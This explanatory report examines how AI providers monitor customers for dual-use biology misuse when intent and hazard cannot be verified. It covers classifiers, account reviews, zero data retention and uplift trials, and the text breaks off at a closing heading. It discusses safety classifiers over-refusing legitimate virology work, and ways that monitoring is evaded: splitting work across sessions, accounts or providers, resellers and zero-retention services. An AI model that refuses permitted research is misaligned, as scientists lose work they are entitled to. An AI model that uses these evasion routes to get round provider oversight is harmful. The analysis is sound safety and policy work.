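# Acting on partial evidence of dangerous use when no one can verify that a hazard threshold has been crossed

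## What is the problem?

Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models watch how customers use them. The people and software that do this, together called the monitor, look for fraud, hacking, and attempts to build weapons that could kill a great many people. Biology is particularly hard to monitor because making a vaccine and making a weapon require some of the same knowledge, and because a company sees only part of a scientist's work. A monitor may therefore find a customer whose work could be dangerous but have no way to tell whether it is. The company still has to choose a response, which may be to do nothing.

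In an invented example, a virologist opens a paid account with an AI provider, using an email service that hides its users' names. Over three weeks she sends several hundred messages. She asks for summaries of papers on how a bird virus adapts to mammals, then for help planning experiments on that adaptation in laboratory animals, then for help interpreting some earlier data. She also asks the model once to tighten the wording of a grant application. She clearly knows her subject, and she never mentions harming anyone.

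The provider knows her field, an email address and the messages it has kept. It does not know her name, whether the laboratory she alludes to exists, whether a safety committee has approved the experiments, which viruses are in the freezer, or who pays for the work. It also does not know which colleagues she consults, which other AI models she uses, or what parts of the plan she never typed. She is hypothetical, but in 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed several similar cases of working scientists whose purpose it could not establish.

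### What the words mean in her case

Her research is dual use, meaning that it can be used for good or harm. A public health laboratory that knows which changes help a bird virus live in mammals can recognize a dangerous strain early on a farm. The same knowledge would help someone trying to make such a strain. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, discusses a similar question, about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize, and argues that its wording cannot settle whether a model should answer, because that depends on who is asking and why. This argument applies only to a gray zone, since a request for help in killing people can be judged without context. The virologist can explain who she is, but an impostor could type the same explanation.

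The hazard threshold is the point at which an activity could materially help someone cause mass harm. For the virologist, it lies somewhere between a summary of published papers and a working plan for a virus that spreads among people, but nobody has established exactly where. There is also no agreed minimum for what counts as mass harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes among severe risks a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties one of its biological thresholds to weapons whose consequences could equal or exceed those of COVID-19, which killed millions.

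Those company documents deal mainly with a different threshold, the capability threshold, which is a level of model ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. It describes the model, not the customer. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to develop a new weapon. OpenAI has similar thresholds. Its bottom tier includes minor help to experts, its middle tier covers meaningful help to novices, and its top tier includes help that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

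A trained virologist working with a known virus and without visible large funding fits none of these descriptions well. More importantly, a developer may correctly judge that its model has crossed a capability threshold and still not know whether her experiments have crossed the hazard threshold. A very capable model could have only harmless users, and a scientist could do something terrible with help from a weak model or without any model.

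Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI model than with the other means available to them. If a graduate student or a free statistics program could have given the virologist the same analysis, her uplift is close to zero, even if the topic is alarming. Measured uplift therefore depends on the comparison, and developers choose different ones. OpenAI compares the help novices get with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, for its higher threshold, suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Neither comparison matches the virologist's own situation, because she could also use a rival model.

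Researchers run experiments on uplift, for example by comparing how well one group performs a task with an AI model and another performs it with only the internet. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that law, treaties and the danger of publishing the results often lead researchers to test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. It also reports a continuing dispute over whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mainly puts a weapon within reach of novices. The average result for volunteers on a substitute task is useful for deciding how to release a model, but it is weak evidence of how much the model is helping one expert who is three weeks into her own project.

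The monitor therefore has partial evidence about her, meaning signs that raise the probability of dangerous use without establishing it. Three such signs are the topic, the anonymous email address, and the absence of any named institution. Each could have an innocent explanation. People who work on controversial viruses have reasons to guard their privacy, and few customers tell a chatbot where they work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, acknowledges that it is hard to define abusive patterns of use without also catching benign research or intruding on users' privacy.

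The absence of warning signs is no easier to interpret than their presence. Anthropic argues that open malice often indicates an unsophisticated actor, since a capable one knows that providers are watching and tries to look plausible. This is probably right, but it means that innocent-looking messages can do little to clear an honest scientist, because a careful attacker would send similar ones.

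### Three things the provider does not know

Behind the uncertainty about the virologist there are three separate questions:

1. What does she intend?
2. What could her activity lead to, whatever she intends?
3. How much does the model add to what she could do anyway?

This report calls these three questions intent, consequence and uplift. A good answer to one does not settle the others.

Suppose the provider knows for certain that she means well, works at a university and wants better warning of the next pandemic. Her experiments might still produce a virus that escapes from the laboratory, or findings that somebody else could misuse. Anthropic raises both worries about real research of this kind. Her intentions may also differ from those of the people she works for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, employed thousands of researchers, and according to Anthropic's account,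 most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned its real purpose only when they were promoted to an inner circle. The others could have answered questions about their motives honestly without revealing that purpose.

Suppose instead that the provider establishes how serious the consequences could be. A panel of virologists reads the whole plan and agrees that it could well produce a virus that infects mammals more easily. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a change in the range of hosts that a virus can infect among the outcomes that may make research too dangerous for federal funding. But the panel's finding would be consistent with the user being either a weapons maker or a conscientious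 scientist with a risky project. It also wouldn't establish whether the model contributed to the danger. If the model only corrected her grammar, closing her account would not affect the experiments.

Finally, measuring uplift, or how much the model helped, does not establish whether the research is dangerous. A provider might review every message and conclude that the model did mostly clerical work, as Anthropic estimated in one of its real cases. That would give the company some reassurance about its own role, but the research may be just as dangerous, and the company may be one of the few outsiders who know about it. If the review instead found that the model had saved the researcher months, that would not prove anything sinister, because the provider sells the model to scientists for that purpose.

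People usually want to know about intent first, but harm can happen by accident, without any intent. The other two, consequence and uplift, are both necessary, at least for any harm to which the model contributed, because help with something harmless does no damage and a model that added nothing did not contribute. Intent still greatly affects how likely the harm is and what response would be fair. A careless scientist needs a safety committee, but that would not be a suitable response to a poisoner.

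Intent, consequence and uplift also call for different kinds of inquiry. An identity check gives weak evidence about intent, because confirming a real name and a real university rules out some impostors but doesn't reveal anyone's plans. Verifying the virologist's passport is therefore useful, but the provider learns nothing about her experiments from it. Judging consequence takes people who know the virus, and judging uplift takes people who know the model and what else the customer had access to.

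### Two ways to be wrong

The provider can err by stopping legitimate work or by letting dangerous work continue. Wybitul calls these mistakes over-refusals and under-refusals when they concern single answers, and the provider can make the same mistakes when deciding about a whole account.

If the virologist is what she seems and the provider cuts her off, she loses time and perhaps a grant, research that might have given warning of an outbreak slows down, and she may come under suspicion she cannot disprove. These harms are easy to overlook in an average. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring proof of identity or training for every question about pathogens would inconvenience only 0.85% of queries. Such a system would barely affect most customers, but it would disrupt most of a virologist's working day.

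If the customer is not what she seems, or if she is and her project is reckless, the provider keeps helping with something that could end in an epidemic. In any single case, this error is much less likely than stopping an innocent customer, but it could be far worse, so deciding how much evidence should justify each response is partly a matter of calculation. However, the provider cannot eliminate both errors by adjusting the monitor's sensitivity, because a stricter setting stops more innocent customers along with more dangerous ones. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about classifiers, the programs that sort messages or accounts into categories such as permitted and high-risk biology. It found that in highly technical dual-use fields, a classifier cannot reliably identify intent and so cannot both protect the benefits and prevent the harm. The provider needs more information to make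 fewer errors of both kinds.

Waiting for conclusive evidence is risky because the model goes on answering in the meantime, and nobody can take back advice that the virologist has already read. Keeping the account open during an inquiry risks helping someone dangerous, while suspending it risks interrupting legitimate research. Conclusive evidence may also come too late to be useful, since the surest proof that an experiment can adapt a virus to mammals is the adapted virus. Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who hold out for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting may still be right, since another week of messages might clear the virologist entirely. But the provider needs a reason to wait, as it would for any other choice,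 and some idea of what it expects to learn.

Developers have already adopted a rule for uncertainty about models, which is to take precautions when they cannot rule out danger. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had, and Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models on similar grounds. The same rule would not work for customers. A provider could rule out danger for hardly any virologist, because it cannot see what she does in her laboratory or know what she intends. A mistaken precaution about a customer also falls on one person, rather than slightly inconveniencing many users as a mistaken precaution about a model does.

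### An older problem

DNA suppliers and research overseers faced this problem before AI companies did because they control something a scientist needs before starting an experiment. Suppliers control the material and overseers control money or permission, so both have to judge work before its results exist. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tried out software that compared orders with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins. A match shows what a customer wants but not why, so suppliers who follow the published guidance also check the customer. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* describes how a suspicious order leads to further questions about the user's legitimacy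 and the intended use. Research overseers had to include the uncertainty in their definitions. The US policy of 2012 covered work that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge open to dangerous misuse, as quoted in *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR). AI developers had no such decisions to make while their models knew little biology. But by 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, as Bengio and colleagues report, so virologists had good reason to use it.

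## What can an AI company see of a customer's work?

Software does nearly all of the monitoring. At Anthropic and OpenAI, fast programs check messages as they arrive, and slower, more capable programs examine what those flag. People review an account after repeated or serious concerns, and sometimes investigate it together with other accounts that seem to belong to the same customer. Each stage uses more context than the last but covers fewer customers.

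### From one message to a whole account

In the first stage, Anthropic uses language models called classifiers to read messages and answers in real time and stop the main model from giving information that a weapon-maker would need. These classifiers must be quick because the customer is waiting. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company therefore runs stronger classifiers afterwards, when it can use more computation, mainly to find people who got past the first ones.

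Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the safeguards on older models mostly kept novices from re-creating known biological weapons, while those on recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, restrict a wide range of dual-use research questions. The same question from the invented virologist might therefore set off an alarm on one model and not on another.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a process with more steps. In higher-risk uses, a classifier monitors the numerical activity inside the model as it writes an answer. If that activity resembles what usually precedes harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Topical classifiers also scan every conversation, but they detect only whether it concerns biology and chemistry, or hacking. If it does, a language model called a safety reasoner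 compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI lists troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus among the help it restricts at this step, so the virologist's ordinary work could trigger a block.

Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* compares the way OpenAI sorted biological content in 2025 to a traffic light. Red content was direct help with weapons that had no legitimate purpose, and the system blocked it at once. Yellow content could be dangerous but might have a proper scientific use, and the model usually responded only in general terms. Green content was basic science. Most of the virologist's questions would have been yellow.

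Flags on single messages add up, and an OpenAI account that passes certain thresholds, which the company does not publish, may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may act against dual-use work if it finds signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". Anthropic uses a program that summarizes several flagged conversations together, and its threat intelligence staff investigate the most worrying accounts.

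An investigation can change how a customer's earlier work looks. In one case, Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small Russian team that was using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the accounts held only ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who opened any one of them alone would have had no reason to worry. Seeing all nine would also have shown that most of the team's business was harmless.

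### How often the filters are wrong

The companies have published some test results, mostly for single requests. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked all the material they were tested on from an internal trial about planning a biological attack. They also blocked 64.6% of a public set of questions on topics close to weapons of mass destruction, and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, a public set of hard practical problems for virologists. Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the public sets, because their creators had left out the questions most directly useful for weapons. A working virologist could fairly read the 72.3% as an estimate of how often the classifiers would block her questions.

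False alarms were more evident in another experiment, in which Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could correct this by training the classifier on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

OpenAI's newer safeguards involve a similar trade-off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested them with requests it had labeled in advance as harmful or benign. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also refused 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals and noted that the answers a model does give can vary considerably in risk.

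These results are all for individual requests, and nobody can use them to calculate the chance that a reviewer will misjudge a customer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an error rate for its account reviews, although a scientist can lose access altogether at that stage. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

### Which signs bear on intent

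The messages are the richest evidence in an account. They show what the customer asked for and what the model supplied, so they provide direct evidence about uplift. A reviewer who knows the science can also use them to assess consequence. The messages establish intent only if the customer states a harmful purpose.

A pattern of requests over time can add evidence. Somebody who keeps rewording a refused request, or who moves steadily from background reading toward working instructions, looks more purposeful than somebody who asks once. But honest projects also move from reading to planning to data, as the virologist's did over her three weeks. Patterns also take time to form. According to Teran, OpenAI reasoned in 2025 that building a biological weapon would require weeks or months of help, and Anthropic assumed much the same about people without expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its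 protection was weaker where a little guidance would be enough. An expert may need only a little, and in one of the biology cases Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a customer got a complete grant application from Claude in about an hour.

The customer's institution affects how plausible their account of the work is and what resources they have for it. A military laboratory is a weak reason to look more closely. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Customers can also lie about where they work. One posed as a manufacturer in the American defense industry while writing a proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic assessed that this customer was associated with a Chinese defense company.

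The facts that a provider can establish most firmly are often the least relevant to whether a customer's work is dangerous. Location mostly matters for enforcing the provider's rules. Anthropic does not offer its models in certain countries, and a person who uses them from there violates its terms even if the request is harmless. The violation gives the company a clear reason to close the account without settling the harder question of whether the work is dangerous. A stolen card proves fraud, and a card that pays for several accounts may connect them, but neither has much to do with what a customer is making.

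Concealment is harder to interpret, and its meaning depends largely on what the customer is hiding. Disguising a location suggests that the customer wants a service that isn't offered there, and a student might do it to get help with homework. Disguising the purpose of the work is more serious. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that hid its goals and the fact that its software was meant for guided rockets and missiles. But this kind of secrecy can also be innocent, as a drug company might well hide the name of a promising molecule from an outside supplier. A reviewer has to consider these signs together. OpenAI says that in cybersecurity it uses a variety of them to judge an account's potential for misuse and the user's apparent intent.

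### How experts tell a company what to look for

A company needs to know what dangerous content looks like to recognize it, but the people who know the most about nuclear weapons often cannot share what they know because it is secret. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

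For a year, NNSA staff tested Claude in a secure environment to see what sensitive information it might reveal. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts it had generated. It sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

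In preliminary tests the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a missed weapons prompt. These misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the weapons prompts, so weapons prompts must have been about 73% of the total, a far larger share than in real traffic. The perfect record on harmless prompts therefore comes from a fairly small number of examples, all of them invented.

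The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of its real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing those events. The program that summarizes flagged conversations together then correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know about the classifier. This is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence that the classifier can catch blatant requests than that it can catch careful ones.

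The method could help in biology, where specialists also know things that an AI company does not. However, the nuclear indicators depend on a fairly clear difference between weapons work and civilian subjects such as medicine or power generation. The virologist's topic has no such clear difference, so a list of indicators might show only that her work is sensitive, which the company already suspects.

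### When every request looks ordinary

A classifier can also fail because no single message is alarming. One customer in Anthropic's 2026 disclosures claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. This buyer asked Claude to find suppliers, draft quote requests, prepare tender documents and compare costs. The goods included German-made instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand solar wafers of the kind used in space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Any purchasing clerk might ask for help with such tasks, and the buyer said the magnetic instruments were for civilian biomedical work.

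The same account contained briefings for the buyer's director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls and explained how the goods would reach Russia through another country. For some orders, the buyer also cited contracts with Russian government and defense customers. Anthropic concluded that the goods were probably for such customers, but it could not confirm the final user for the other orders. It banned the account and said that this kind of activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems ordinary.

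Anthropic could connect the routine requests to the revealing ones because the buyer made both from one account. If the buyer had written the briefings without Claude, the rest would have looked like ordinary purchasing by someone who said little about the end customer. It could be just as hard to tell what a laboratory is doing from its orders, spreadsheets and emails to suppliers.

Some customers deliberately divide their work. The Yemeni group spread its missile software over many sessions so that no single session would reveal the whole project. Others use several companies' models, or a model of their own. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defenses also ran a separate model on an internal network, which Anthropic could not see. Providers share findings about such customers with each other, but only after one of them has noticed something.

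Sometimes an AI company cannot see what kind of business a customer is running. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money.

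### Resellers

The account holder and the person typing are often different people. Many legitimate businesses build products on an AI model and pass their customers' messages to it. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can trace bad behavior to one person without acting against the others. But a reseller that wants to hide its customers has no reason to label them honestly.

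Anthropic found unauthorized resellers behind many of its 2026 cases. One account in the biology cases was relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A reviewer who looks for a pattern in such an account's history may be combining the work of unrelated people, such as a virologist, a novelist and an accountant. One person's messages may also be spread across several accounts. Anthropic attributed one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, and when it banned the accounts, the traffic moved to another pool.

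Identity checks on the account holder do little to show who is sending the requests. In one hacking case, criminals used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks, while the account was in a victim's name. Some people may not know they are using Claude. Anthropic reports that certain AI companies secretly forwarded their users' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training.

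### Messages that nobody keeps

Some business customers pay for a service with zero data retention. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it, the company does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them, and its staff cannot read them. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this service. Software can still check each exchange as it happens, but without a record it cannot compare one exchange with the next. In an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), a user asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

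In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, explaining that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. As the company expected, the rule was unpopular. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft was among the businesses that restricted their own use of the models. Anthropic changed the policy in less than three months.

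Both companies have since settled on similar compromises, in which the customer can hold the data and software searches it for patterns. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a version in which automated systems check a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons. The systems send flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to review the activity. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from the fall of 2026 and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime. Its help pages suggest that the 30-day rule still applies to organizations outside that offer.

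OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity but none of the content. OpenAI can restrict the customer on that basis, and the customer may choose to share more to appeal. The company's terms now require customers who combine this system with zero retention to set up storage they control, and OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

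These arrangements should work well for a bank that worries about a stolen password or a rogue employee. They are much less suited to cases where the organization itself is the problem. If Biopreparat had been a customer on Anthropic's terms, its own management would have received the warnings about Biopreparat. On OpenAI's terms, OpenAI would have learned that something biological and severe was going on, and would have had to decide what to do without reading any of it. Limiting the service to approved organizations reduces this risk but does not remove it. One reseller in Anthropic's biology cases used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers, many of them virologists, were asking.

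### The laboratory

Even a provider that kept every message would learn about an experiment only what people chose to tell the model. Anthropic learned that the Yemeni group had test-fired a rocket because the test apparently failed and the engineers came back within hours to ask Claude why. They would have had less reason to mention a successful test. The group had also built a simulation program that did not need Claude, so closing its accounts did not necessarily stop its work. The virologist's provider, likewise, may hear about her animals if the results confuse her but hear nothing if the virus adapts as she expected.

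## Why can no one say for certain whether a model's help is dangerous enough?

Even if the virologist's provider could see everything she did in her laboratory, it would still have to judge how much its model was helping her and whether that much help was dangerous. Before releasing a model, developers study a general version of this problem by testing whether the model could help someone cause mass harm.

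### How developers test

The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it questions with known answers, such as those in the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude's score on this test rose from below that of world-class experts to comfortably above it within a year. Newer tests give a model software tools and a practical job. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets tasks in DNA design and laboratory automation, and the best AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) matched or exceeded the human experts who tried the same tasks.

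In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model as an attacker might and judge its answers. They can find dangerous abilities that nobody thought to write a test question about. However, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that an alarming answer proves only that a model can produce one, not that people with the model generally do better than people without it.

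Uplift trials make that comparison directly. In several trials at Anthropic, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a hypothetical biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans and gave much higher scores to participants who had used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4.

### Three recent trials

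*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory up to that time. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks working with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training in safety and in using language models, but not in biology. About half, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

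Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. More of the model users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

This trial was too small to settle much because the tasks were harder than its designers expected. They had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

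Novices did far better with models when the work needed only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people, some with backgrounds in fields such as English and philosophy and others with scientific training and programming experience. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. That comparison may favor the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. A few participants also found some of the questions online. But the models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so people who learned to use them better might gain more.

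Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested whether a model that Amazon had not yet released helped people plan attacks. They recruited 527 people, most with a little relevant education, to write attack plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The team had decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one.

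The biological plans showed no material uplift, although experts judged that 19% of those written with the model reflected expert-level instruction. Only the radiological plans exceeded the criteria. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the criteria. Since nobody carried out any of the plans, the scores are experts' predictions of what would have happened.

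These results are compatible because growing cells, answering questions and writing plans are different skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

### Why the results do not settle the matter

Each of these tests measures a substitute for how much a model would help a real attacker. Anthropic calls its own planning trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and an attacker's persistence. Other tests are more remote, such as one in which a model invents new methods in computational biology. OpenAI calls this test a "useful proxy" for scientific creativity, which might open routes to threats that are hard to anticipate (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). A high score would be evidence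 that the model is inventive, but it would take several more inferences to conclude that the model could help someone make a weapon.

A result for one kind of user may also be wrong for another. The models in Hong's trial frequently gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize such mistakes. The virologist would probably catch them and ask better questions, so a model might help her more than it helps a beginner, but she also needs less help. The laboratory trials described here enrolled novices, so they cannot show which effect is larger. They also provide little evidence about a chemist or a programmer who uses a model to fill gaps in their knowledge of biology.

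Models increasingly work with specialized biological tools, such as programs that design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have abilities that are not apparent when developers test each part alone. An agent might help a beginner use a tool that once required an expert, or help an expert design something that neither the expert nor the tool could have produced before. Users also no longer have to do all the laboratory work themselves. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a collaboration in which GPT-5 designed and carried out 36,000 experiments through an automated laboratory, though such laboratories can still handle only particular kinds of work.

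Results also go out of date quickly, sometimes before a model's release. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the fall of 2026 and found it highly capable, but saw no distinct step change in biology. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes an early variant, tested with its outer filters off, that rarely refused a set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, but a tester who saw only the early variant would have had a quite different impression of the model.

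Even if a perfect trial proved that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 7%, someone would still have to make a value judgment about whether that increase is too much. Experts consulted by NTI complained that the field has focused on measurement without first agreeing on how much risk is tolerable, so nobody can turn the measurements into policy.

### Shown, ruled out, or neither

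A developer that had chosen a threshold could conclude that the model crosses it, that the model does not, or that the evidence is consistent with both. A developer can easily mistake a failure to find uplift for a finding that there is none.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If their statistical assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is in that range. If a developer had set its threshold at tripling the chance of success, the whole interval would fall below it, and the trial would be good evidence that mid-2025 models did not cross it for novices doing such work. If the threshold were a doubling, it would fall inside the interval, and the developer could not tell whether the models had crossed it.

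If the threshold were again a doubling, Zhang and colleagues would instead have shown that models cross it for accuracy on computer tasks, because their whole interval lies above two. Whether a developer can rule out danger therefore depends on the threshold, the task and the size of the trial, as well as the model.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could not rule out danger. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the company's lower weapons threshold to need only basic safeguards. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some weapons-related tests, so Anthropic decided to prepare stronger protections for its next, most advanced model, partly to gain experience with them before they became necessary.

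Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tests, and some outside red-teamers said it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed the threshold, but it activated the protections because it could no longer rule this out. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers to block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company was still evaluating Opus 4 and said it might return to the basic safeguards if they proved sufficient.

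Anthropic did not apply this reasoning in every case. It determined that Opus 4 did not need the next, stricter level of protection, and that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, was not close to the threshold for the new safeguards. The evidence about Opus 4 was suggestive but came mostly from written work. Anthropic's only laboratory trial, in 2024, had eight participants and found no uplift. All eight did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many believed. Hong's much larger trial suggests that this is too simple, because participants often managed to grow cells but very few completed the whole sequence.

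By 2026, Anthropic was describing its models in stronger terms. According to NTI, it classified Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, as giving meaningful uplift to users with some technical background, but not help equivalent to an expert's in developing novel catastrophic weapons. Anthropic considered the catastrophic biological risk that remained with its safeguards in place "very low but not negligible". OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in an equivalent tier the same month. A company can assign a tier as a precaution, so these classifications don't prove that anyone had demonstrated the uplift in a laboratory.

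### What happened to GPT-5's rating

OpenAI began to use similar reasoning in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks for its users. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the company "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice, but that the risk was "very real" (Fortune, 2025). In August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its slower reasoning model as High, its tier for models that can meaningfully help novices. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model, acknowledges that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" of this ability and describes the decision as precautionary.

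A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the fall of 2025, even though employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. This account comes from a summary in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which does not give the new rating or OpenAI's reason for the change.

OpenAI's published documents do not record a downgrade. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) stated that the company was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and chemistry. A copy of the GPT-5 system card from September 2026 still had the original wording.

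The November addendum covered both a fast version, Instant, and a slower one, Thinking, without distinguishing between them in its rating. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from the following May, describes that model as the first Instant model the company treated as High. The November rating may therefore have applied only to Thinking. The newspaper may have been describing a change to the fast models or to an internal assessment. Either would be compatible with the public documents, but this is a guess. Whatever happened in 2025, OpenAI treated both GPT-5.6 models it released for ChatGPT in August 2026 as High, according to its document for that release.

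### Should a developer assume the worst until it can rule it out?

The reasoning behind these decisions can be laid out as an argument with four premises:

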